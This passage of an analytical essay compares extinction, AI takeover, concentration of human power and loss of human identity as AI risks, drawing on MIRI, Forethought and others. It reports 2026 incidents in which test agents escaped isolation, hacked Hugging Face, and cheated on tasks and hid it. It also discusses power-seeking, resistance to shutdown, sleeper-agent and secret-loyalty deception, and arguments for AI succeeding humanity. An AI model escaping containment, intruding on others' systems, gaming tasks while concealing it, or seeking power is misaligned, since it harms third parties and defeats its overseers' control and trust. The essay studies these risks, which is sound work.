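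One reader of *Against Maxipok* defended the principle by pointing out that Bostrom himself called it "at best" a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. The reader also suggested that most permanent arrangements that move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes that Maxipok already covers. If so, mild cases like the world government would be rare. The reader offers this as an intuition, and MacAskill and Assadi's 5% is also an assumption, so the disagreement is about how much value a flawed but permanent political order would destroy.

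Another commenter thought that Maxipok would be easier for rival states to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a good reason for a treaty against extinction but a weaker one for a treaty against existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define it, because the three governments would first have to agree on what counts as a tyranny.

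## The case for treating extinction and AI takeover separately

Some analysts object to grouping extinction with tyranny, because they think AI threatens extinction first and in a different way. The best known work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. They expect that a superintelligence, an AI substantially better than humans at everything, would kill everyone if anybody built one with today's methods. If they are right, it hardly matters which government or company owns it.

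The proposed category groups extinction with one of its possible causes, AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain power that humans cannot take back. People at MIRI treat the two as a single danger because they expect takeover to end in extinction, but either could happen without the other. Some reasons for a separate category therefore apply to extinction from any cause, while others apply to takeover whether or not it leads to extinction.

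In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three of the most cited scientists in the field. The statement mentions no other harm from AI, which made it easier for people who agreed on little else to sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also separates human extinction from existential risk.

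In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like present techniques would almost certainly cause human extinction. This is a much stronger claim than that of the 2023 signatories, who called extinction a risk.

### From training to takeover

Their causal argument begins with how developers make AI systems, which Soares describes as "grown not crafted" in an interview with the Future of Life Institute (2025). Engineers write a fairly short program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system produces the outputs they want. They don't write the system's aims into those numbers, and nobody can yet work out the aims by reading the numbers.

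*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the argument, compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want other things, such as sweet and fatty food. That craving once went along with healthy eating, but it stopped doing so after people learned to make junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similar substitutes for the goals their developers intended. A weak system with such goals would seem to behave as intended, but once it could find new ways to satisfy them, its behaviour would no longer match what the developers wanted. MIRI also thinks choosing a safe goal is hard, but considers that the lesser problem because developers don't know how to reliably give a system any chosen goal.

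MIRI next argues that capable systems will pursue their aims persistently. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about winning but changes its plans to get around whatever its opponent does. Completing long projects in the real world also requires getting around obstacles, and customers will pay for AI that can do this, so companies have good reason to build systems that persist.

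More money, computing power and influence will help with almost any aim, while being switched off or given a different aim will not. Philosophers call this "instrumental convergence". The computer scientist Yann LeCun has objected that superintelligent machines will have no desire for self-preservation unless someone programs it into them. MIRI replies that a system needs no such desire, because staying switched on helps it achieve nearly any aim. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put this step more cautiously in a six-premise version of the argument, holding that agents much more intelligent than people would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were faulty.

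MIRI describes several ways a superintelligence's search for power could kill people. Humans depend on land, water and sunlight that it could put to other uses. Humans might also build a rival, which would give the first superintelligence a reason to remove them. Even if humans posed no threat, it might expand its industry so quickly that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

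As a minimum estimate of what people would face, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as normal humans and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time and that technology would not advance ten thousand times as fast, but it still expects such a nation to win any conflict, much as a modern army would defeat a medieval one.

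A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and says it depends on three open questions. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three premises that the book defends at length: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The article also identifies two premises that the book relies on just as heavily but barely defends.

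The premise about what a superintelligence would want looks weaker than the one about what it could do. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for humans, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers select systems that do roughly what people ask, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Nobody yet knows how far the goals a superintelligence learned in training would drift from what its developers intended, because that is an empirical question and no such system exists to test.

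Whether an AI takeover leads to extinction also depends on how complete the misalignment is. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive, because doing so would use only a tiny part of its resources. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad* reports that Yudkowsky has argued a misaligned superintelligence would not care about people at all. Economists might argue that a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

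### The 2026 incidents

Between May and July 2026 OpenAI tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in a software environment it had tried to isolate. Some agents found unexpected ways to communicate, coordinated and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some assigned tasks were impossible without cheating, and some agents cheated and tried to hide it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, and OpenAI realised only after the event that its own agents had carried it out.

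The incidents are good evidence that agents can act well beyond their instructions. They are also consistent with instrumental convergence, because access to the internet and to other people's computers is useful for many tasks. But they are not evidence that the agents intended to take over, since an agent can cheat on a test without seeking lasting power, and the faulty tasks gave some agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat. The incidents also don't show that agents could take over, because people noticed the attack, traced it and responded. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, called the risk from existing models "low" in September 2026, although he worries a great deal about their successors.

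### Irreversibility and the single attempt

Extinction is irreversible, whereas people living under a brutal regime might one day overthrow it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) concludes that preventing extinction must come first, because all other efforts to make society resilient are worthless if humanity dies out.

MIRI adds that developers would have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. It argues that testing can't settle this beforehand, because how a system behaves with no real opportunity to seize power may not show what it would do with one. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) gives the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander, which engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its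 antenna. They never regained contact, because the mistake had destroyed their means of correcting it. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that even after such a loss, a space agency can pay for another spacecraft.

Critics reply that developers will learn from many failures of weaker systems before they build one that could take over. The attack on Hugging Face was one such failure. Yudkowsky accepts that experience helps but doubts that it transfers well enough. French generals learned a great deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but in 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes, which the French had thought too difficult to cross quickly. One commenter on *Irretrievability* answers that the dispute is over how much developers can learn, which analogies with space probes and forts can't settle.

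Conquest, unlike extinction, can sometimes be reversed. The German occupation of France ended after about four years, when foreign armies drove the Germans out. France could recover because its people had survived and had allies abroad. But a regime that ruled the whole world would face no foreign armies, and if nobody inside could remove it either, its rule would be as irreversible as extinction.

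Only extinction is *certain* to last, and people who want separate categories can cite this in reply. But this is a difference in probability, which Greaves's definition based on expected value already takes into account. It also doesn't separate AI takeover from tyranny, because people who survived a takeover might eventually regain control.

### Agreement across politics

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, prefers to use "existential risk" only for extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post about his work with David Krueger, explains that people can argue indefinitely about which futures are as bad as extinction but mostly agree on what extinction is. A few cases are unclear, such as a world where everyone has become a digital copy of their own mind. Critch calls the other large dangers "societal-scale risks" and doesn't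 want the people working on them to split over whether they are worse than extinction.

Critch gives the example of an economy in which many people use many AI systems, and some quickly become rich while others become poor. People will disagree about whether such technology is aligned with human values, and Critch thinks they should debate it. They can find out whether the technology has led to human extinction without settling that debate.

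The risk of extinction also gives rival governments a common interest in preventing it. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) cites the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war. A treaty against tyranny would be much harder to negotiate because it would condemn some of the governments involved.

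Governments that agree extinction would be terrible may still disagree about whether a particular machine would cause it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the book's online supplement, argues that no country would race ahead if it "seriously understood" the threat. But a government that believes it can control a superintelligence will think the race is worth winning. Nuclear diplomats had less of this difficulty because everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. The survey by Coleman and colleagues, in which Americans gave extinction a low priority, suggests that agreement doesn't guarantee urgency either.

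In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and former national security officials, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The requirement for public support would apply even to a superintelligence that posed no risk of extinction, so the appeal was partly about who gets to decide whether to build one.

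### Whether alignment must come first

MIRI sets the fear of dictators aside mainly because it thinks a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) would defeat its dictator too. A ruler who builds one doesn't "have" it, MIRI says; "rather, the ASI has you". Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to companies. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, he rates OpenAI's management below the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's staff above it, but says "none of this makes a difference". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that nobody yet decides what values the most capable systems will have, because nobody has solved alignment.

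This argument applies only to systems powerful enough to overthrow the people who run them. A government can use much weaker, obedient AI to watch its citizens, and could do a lot of damage that way before anyone built a superintelligence.

If alignment succeeds, who commands the systems matters much more. Kokotajlo expects that a handful of companies might each run millions of copies of a few top models, so the values of about ten artificial minds could direct almost everything. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that someone with a superintelligence would probably have "a decisive advantage over all other actors in the world". The forum post *Alignment to Evil* warns that an organisation able to set such a system's goals could choose ones that serve only itself, especially if the organisation answers to an authoritarian.

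A simple calculation shows when alignment should come first. Let *a* be the chance that developers align the first superintelligence, and *t* the chance that whoever then commands it sets up a permanent tyranny. If misalignment always ends in extinction and the two outcomes are equally bad, the chance of catastrophe is

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *t*.

The numbers in the table are invented. In both cases *t* starts at 20%.

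| Chance of alignment (*a*) | Chance of catastrophe | After raising *a* by 10 points | After lowering *t* by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 84% | 91% |
| 90% | 28% | 20% | 19% |

When alignment is unlikely, improving it does eight times as much good as an equal reduction in the danger of tyranny. Reducing the danger of tyranny does slightly more good when alignment is likely, because *a* is then greater than 1 − *t*. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, so their priorities follow from their estimates. Someone more hopeful about alignment could accept all their reasoning about dictators and still work on constitutions. The calculation also assumes that a ten-point improvement is equally easy in both cases, and nobody knows whether it is.

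Better alignment also makes tyranny more likely in this model, raising its chance from 2% in the first row to 18% in the second. This is still worthwhile if tyranny is no worse than extinction, but if tyranny were ten times as bad, better alignment would make the expected outcome worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* examines how human decisions could produce outcomes at least as bad as extinction. *Would concentration of power be bad*, however, argues that most people have some altruism, and that a few generous rulers could give everyone a very good life while giving up little themselves. Human rule could therefore turn out far better than a takeover by indifferent machines, or far worse if a ruler wanted people to suffer.

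Critch and Krueger call alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society. But Critch thinks researchers need to start planning for many people and many systems with conflicting interests before they have solved alignment. Companies can't sell a powerful system that doesn't do what customers ask, so he expects them to release powerful systems as soon as alignment works, and he thinks it would then be too late to start planning. He also thinks those conflicts could cause extinction even if each system were aligned with its user, much as drivers who each have good reason to use their cars pollute the air for everyone.

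In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) goes further and argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. He thinks the basic danger is the power that a superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escapes their control. His criticism is more damaging to AI companies than to MIRI, which wants a long delay in building superintelligence.

### Technical and legal remedies

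The last argument for separate categories is that the two dangers need different remedies. Preventing takeover requires a way to give AI systems reliable aims, and elections and courts can't supply one. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an international project to build superintelligence safely with an international team of alchemists, who could all agree on the best plan and still fail to turn lead into gold.

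But MIRI's current proposals are mostly political. It believes alignment could take several generations of researchers, and in the meantime it wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and an "off switch", the legal and physical means to shut down the most advanced AI projects. Yudkowsky would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres, supervised under an international treaty. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have the treaty's members destroy it with conventional weapons. Calling the remedies for takeover technical is therefore misleading, at least in the near term.

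The remedies for extinction and AI takeover differ from those for tyranny. Yudkowsky argues that a ban on building superintelligence has to work everywhere, because one built in Iceland would kill people on the other side of the world. In his view, closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the victims. Protection against tyranny can work one country at a time. A country with independent courts and a free press protects its own citizens even if its neighbour has neither, and people who flee the neighbour have somewhere to go.

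A worldwide ban also has to give someone the power to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer concern about that power in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* by noting that states already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. This comparison is reassuring about a ban on one kind of research but less so about supervising AI chips, because the supervisors would decide who could use AI, which has many more ordinary uses than nerve gas.

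## The case that concentrated human power is the greater danger

Some analysts worry more about who will control AI than about what AI might do on its own. They think developers may well succeed in building systems that obey. A small group with an obedient workforce of machines could then govern everyone else without needing their help.

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, calls the concentration of power the largest and most serious category of risk "in the long run". He made this case in *Introducing AI Futures*, the September 2026 essay that launched the team's blog. He writes that the views are his own, not OpenAI's. OpenAI is one of the companies that might end up with such power. He gives no probabilities, so his ranking depends on the mechanism he describes.

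### Labour as a check on rulers

Governments need soldiers and police to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and workers to pay taxes. Ball describes the modern state as the product of long bargaining between the owners of capital, the holders of political power and the people. Ordinary people had bargaining power because rulers could not use force or raise money without them. The philosopher David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion.

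Ball expects AI to remove this dependence in all three areas. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could do most of the civil service's work, and the state could draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of everything it produces. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and a government could tax a few companies instead of millions of workers. Some oil-rich states already raise most of their money without taxing wages, but they still need people to guard the oil fields.

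Refusal to carry out orders has mattered even in democracies. Davidson and colleagues mention the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals didn't stop Nixon, but they showed the whole country what he was doing.

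Even partial automation could weaken this check. Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal order has to pass through ten officials, each with an independent 10% chance of blocking it by refusing or exposing it. The order gets through with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If software that always obeys replaces seven of the officials, the probability rises to 0.9³, or about 73%. Real officials do not act independently, since one resignation can encourage or frighten others, but replacing them with obedient software would still make the order more likely to get through.

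A thousand officials might react to an order in many different ways, but a thousand copies of one AI system would mostly react alike. If developers had trained that system to refuse illegal orders, the check on rulers could be stronger than it is now, but there would be almost no check if they had trained it to put the president's wishes first.

Ball warns that people could lose power while keeping the vote. He borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who doubted that written limits alone would restrain a government. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described such a future to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In her scenario, elections continue and go to whoever offers the most generous handouts. Voters are content because they are getting rich, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.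 This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that a few humans keep their influence.

The history of dictatorship complicates the argument, because rulers who needed their subjects' labour still repressed them. Dictatorships today are as repressive as ever, according to an interview in Fortune (2026) about a recent book on the subject. Forty years ago, many people had expected free markets to weaken autocrats, because citizens who didn't depend on the state for jobs or credit would be freer to oppose it.

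A supporter of Ball's view can answer that dictators' need for human labour limits their power but doesn't prevent dictatorship. Davidson and colleagues point out that even an autocrat has to keep the support of key groups such as the army, and can fall without it. On this reading, AI threatens to remove the last limit on rulers who have already escaped the others. Ball's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how extreme and secure a tyranny could become than about how many tyrannies there will be.

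### Three new risk factors for coups

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a nonprofit that researches how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. They consider systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons design and cyber offence.

They estimate how large a workforce such systems could form. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker, so the copies could do the work of between 5 million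 and 50 billion people.

The bottom of that range is roughly the workforce of a small country, and the top is several times the population of the world. Such a wide range can't support precise conclusions. It also covers only thinking, and replacing soldiers and manual workers would require robots too. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that building robots that match people at every task still requires significant technical progress. But even at the low end, 5 million tireless experts would greatly help a single ruler.

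The risk factor closest to Ball's argument is what they call singular loyalty, meaning AI systems in an important institution obey its leader above everything else. In their military scenario, this happens without a plot. As tension with a rival power rises, officials hurry to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders.

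In another scenario, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch, with minimal checks on whether his instructions are legal. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let him continue.

It would be hard to write rules that reliably prevent AI systems from helping with a coup. Leaders have legitimate authority, and the laws, instructions and ethical norms that a system should follow often conflict. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is. A system that refused whenever it was in doubt would be safer against coups but less useful for everything else, and a government facing a war or a pandemic might not accept that loss.

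AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while actually serving one person. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is most likely to arrange this, because the company's systems could pass a hidden loyalty on to the systems they help build, and governments might eventually buy some of those. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. These experiments show that developers can train a system to deceive, but not that an executive could hide a much more flexible loyalty from the whole staff.

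In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought that hiding an AI system's loyalty to a person or small group would be very difficult, because researchers had produced only basic deception in AI and the technical work was too extensive to escape notice. They expect it to become easier if AI takes over AI development and leaves few people to notice. Detection methods will improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its systems.

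The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. Rising costs or a government merger of AI projects could leave one project far ahead of the rest, and AI that speeds up AI research could widen the lead. Within that project, a few executives or officials could keep the best systems to themselves, citing security. They would have far better political and strategic advice than anyone who might oppose them, and would find it easier to arrange the two kinds of loyalty.

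*AI-Enabled Coups* makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In the scenarios it considers most plausible, the person who seizes power starts by seeking much less, and may sincerely believe that holding back would lead to disaster. The paper calls the risk significant if nobody acts, but says countermeasures could make it very low. It is more hopeful about reducing this risk than MIRI's leaders are about preventing extinction.

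### Autocracies, coups and companies

AI-backed oppression could begin in an existing autocracy, through a coup in a democracy, or in a company. The people who gain power differ in each case, and so do the people who might stop them.

| | Repression by an existing autocracy | Coup in a democracy | Domination by a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gains power** | Rulers who already have it | A head of government, general or official who breaks the constitution | Executives or owners who hold no public office |
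| **Main checks today** | Soldiers and officials who might desert; foreign rivals | Courts, legislatures, elections and people who refuse illegal orders | The company's own government; competitors |
| **What AI could change** | The regime needs fewer people to watch and control the population | The plotter no longer needs human supporters | The company becomes too useful or too powerful for its government to restrain |

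An autocracy already holds power at home. Nepali Times' *Can democracy survive AI?* describes a scenario in which the Communist Party of China combines AI with its existing data, economic control and surveillance systems. In the same scenario, the United States drifts towards rule by a few technology magnates, and citizens lose out in both countries. China's repression of political opponents would be familiar, but the magnates in the United States might hold power without ever banning a party or cancelling an election.

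Companies get some of their power from owning the computers that AI runs on. Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in November 2026 that five technology companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. He complained that "a select few" govern the technology with virtually no checks or accountability. The figure suggests that a government that wanted most of the world's AI would have to win over or coerce only a few companies, although the five compete with one another and do not amount to a government themselves.

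Companies and governments can also restrain each other. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay on AI governance, calls a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot". A company that can set conditions on how a military uses its AI may prevent abuses, but it then holds power over public policy that no voter gave it. Which danger seems worse depends on how much one trusts the government and the company.

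The same essay counts such harm as an extreme risk only if it amounts to "enduring and severe global disempowerment of the majority of people". A coup confined to one country does not meet that standard, nor does a police state that its neighbours can contain. But a national coup could still lead to extreme risk if the country were so far ahead in AI that its new rulers could dominate every other state. This is why Davidson and colleagues worry most about coups in the leading AI powers.

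### Surveillance and the need for police

Autocracies can benefit from AI long before it can replace an army. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems loyal to a leader could help a government with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents, even if the armed forces never used them. AI might also help autocratic rulers process enough information to govern well, which they have often struggled to do.

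Tools like these let the people who carry out repression do more work, but they don't replace those people. Police can use a camera that recognises faces to find out where a protester lives, but an officer still has to make the arrest. If cameras let ten officers do the work of a hundred, the ruler has to keep only ten loyal. The argument about illegal orders applies here too, because a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer who might refuse.

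Even very strong evidence that AI surveillance stops protests would show only that AI makes ordinary oppression more effective, not that a regime could survive the desertion of its own security forces. No government has yet replaced its soldiers and police with machines, so nobody has been able to observe such a regime. The fear of a permanent tyranny therefore rests on a forecast about what AI will be able to do, whereas more thorough repression would require only modest improvements to tools that governments can already buy.

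### Forethought's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

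Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes in the post are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. Nonplus rates them lower mainly because the company's own government could notice the threat and block it.

These figures are one person's judgement, and the ranges around them are wide. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep an author's opinions consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence. The ordering of the routes is probably more informative than the percentages, because it follows from a reason that readers can assess for themselves, namely that governments, unlike companies, have armies.

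The assumptions also make the 23% estimate higher than an overall forecast would be. If superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving this century, and developers then had a 50% chance of aligning it, the overall probability of control by fewer than 25 people through aligned AI would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9%. The 80% and 50% figures are invented, and different ones would change the result a great deal.

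The 23% figure covers control by fewer than 25 people, which isn't the same as tyranny. Such a small group might rule generously, and the figure would exclude a ruling party with thousands of members even if it were cruel for centuries.

### Resistance from governments, rivals and citizens

One objection is that other powerful people would resist. Governments can break up or nationalise companies, courts can rule against presidents, and foreign states can arm themselves against a country that is pulling ahead. Davidson and colleagues themselves argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against coups, since none of them can be sure who would carry one out, and a president could be the target of a disloyal general.

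This objection is strongest against domination by a company, and nonplus's low figure for companies already reflects it. It is less convincing against the two largest routes. An autocracy that overtakes the democracies escapes the foreign rivals that might have contained it. When a president and an AI company work together, each has won over the party best placed to stop it. Courts and legislatures would remain, but they work slowly, and a court can do little if the machines that should enforce its ruling obey the president.

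Another objection is that AI also strengthens citizens. They can use it to search public records for corruption, organise, and get legal advice that once only the rich could afford. Nepali Times puts its hopes in open-source models, which anyone can download and run. In Taiwan, engineers and activists are building one on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to keep advanced AI in the hands of civil society.

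People with a free model still need computers to run it, however. The number of copies a group can run depends on its computing power, so if five companies own more than 70% of AI computing capacity, citizens would be outnumbered in any contest decided by how much work each side could do. They might do better where a small amount of information can have a large effect, as in exposing a secret order.

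Citizens have often resisted their rulers by refusing to cooperate. A general strike, for example, works by stopping the economy. Davidson and colleagues fear that rulers could replace strikers with AI, and a government that didn't need its citizens' work would lose little if they withheld it. Türk remains optimistic that people will eventually challenge unchecked power, citing young people who go offline to regain control of their lives. Going offline may protect their privacy, but it wouldn't put pressure on a government that didn't need them.

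Ball doesn't want to solve the problem by giving everyone unlimited AI, because he thinks a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people would also have the wrong balance of power. He compares the balance he wants to a solar system, in which moons orbit planets, planets orbit a sun, and no body swallows the rest. The comparison doesn't specify how much power each participant should have, which Ball says his team is still working out.

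### Whether the argument depends on alignment

Much of this literature, including Nonplus's estimate, assumes that developers will solve alignment. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post, begins by supposing that AI reliably does what its operators want. MIRI's leaders would say that this assumption excludes the main danger.

Davidson and colleagues reply that coups are a danger whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, developers can align AI to one person as easily as to the public good. If it fails and nobody notices, someone may still attempt a coup with AI that only appears loyal. The coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. If the failure were obvious, people would be less likely to trust the AI with a coup.

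The case of unnoticed failure shows that human tyranny and AI takeover can worsen each other, but it ends in AI takeover, so it doesn't show that tyranny is the greater danger. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the same research, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. If the commenter is right, measures that prevent coups also prevent some AI takeovers, so the remedies overlap more than people who want separate categories suggest.

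Nonplus's figure can be used to calculate how likely alignment would have to be for concentrated power to be the greater danger. Suppose that superintelligence arrives, that developers align it with probability *a*, and that misalignment always leads to AI takeover. The chance of takeover is then 1 − *a*, and the chance of control by fewer than 25 people is 0.23*a*. Control by so few people is more likely than takeover only if *a* is above 1 ÷ 1.23, or about 81%. The threshold changes if one outcome is worse than the other.

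| How bad control by a small group is, compared with AI takeover | Chance of alignment above which it is the greater danger |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 90% |
| Equally bad | 81% |
| Twice as bad | 68% |

So on Forethought's own numbers, people need to be fairly confident about alignment before they rank concentrated power first. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* places the problem among the most pressing in the world but ranks power-seeking AI first. It also notes that some of the same dynamics could help either misaligned AI or the humans in control of AI to seize power.

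Ball thinks people are right to worry about a superintelligence outside human control, and he cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that agents can act in ways their operators never authorised. His claim about the long run can be true even if AI takeover is the more urgent danger. Developers might solve alignment once and keep using the solution, while every new government with an automated army could be tempted to abuse that power. If the chance of a lasting seizure of power were only 0.5% a year, the cumulative chance over a century would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. That calculation assumes the yearly risk stays constant, and Ball's team aims to find institutions that would reduce it.

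## Why loss of human identity is treated as a separate harm

Some people fear that something human could disappear even if nobody kills humanity or rules it by force. "Loss of human identity" covers three of these fears. AI systems could replace humanity. People could change themselves, or let machines change them, until little of the original was left. Or people could stay much as they are, but nobody would need anything they do.

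People dispute these fears for different reasons. Some people in the AI industry openly welcome the replacement of humans, and far more people welcome at least some human enhancement. Hardly anyone wants people to lose their sense of purpose, so the disagreement there is over whether that would happen.

### Replacement by AI successors

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favour of one's own species. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports this and also quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who said that AI could displace people and that "we should not resist succession". In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes people like Page from two older groups who would accept the end of humanity and want no more creatures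 like us: pessimists who think human life contains too much suffering, and radical environmentalists who want to save the rest of nature. People who favour succession instead want humans to be replaced by creatures they consider better.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, sorts these "successionists" by motive in *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers. Accelerationists value intelligence and complexity, and expect natural selection to favour AI anyway. Some utilitarians could reach the same conclusion because they want to maximise total happiness, whoever experiences it. If AI systems can feel, and can get more happiness than humans out of the same resources, that goal favours giving the resources to AI. The essay cites Andrew Critch's estimate that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines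 to be morally better, and one in twenty because they expect machines to be fitter to survive. It mentions no survey behind these figures. Critch's collaborator David Krueger has made a similar claim without numbers, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (the transcript is on openparliament.ca).

Replacement could be violent or peaceful. Humans might have fewer and fewer children while the digital population grew, until the last human died comfortably of old age, without anyone being murdered or oppressed. Hendrycks also thinks people could let replacement happen by standing aside as they were gradually disempowered.

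Greaves explains why an impartial observer might not object to artificial beings replacing humans. She gives two reasons why human extinction would be a greater loss than the extinction of another species. Humans have a much higher capacity for well-being than most animals, and they are intelligent enough to raise their own living standards and perhaps settle other planets. Another kind of being could have both features, so if artificial successors were sentient and intelligent, their replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view. Greaves adds in a footnote that even an AI that felt nothing could take over and humanity could die out without an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of beings who lived well.

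Greaves says that replacement *need not* be a catastrophe, but she doesn't recommend it, and impartial people have practical reasons to be wary of it. Commenters on *Suicidal Compassion* in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* point out that a utilitarian might doubt that AI can feel, or fear that it would be miserable. One adds that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's well-being, including its own, so people who hope for happy successors still have to solve alignment first. These reasons all depend on what people don't yet know, so an impartial observer who became certain that the successors would flourish would have little reason left to prefer humans, which alarms critics such as Hendrycks.

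The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a compromise in which AIs with an enormous capacity for well-being receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks objects in AI Frontiers that humans would be living in a terrarium. Their share would still be large, since 0.01% of the 10²² star systems that a civilisation from Earth might reach is 10¹⁸ systems. His stronger objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. People who value the AIs' share far more than the humans' share might accept a serious risk to the humans' share when they have to choose.

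### Torres on the meaning of "extinction"

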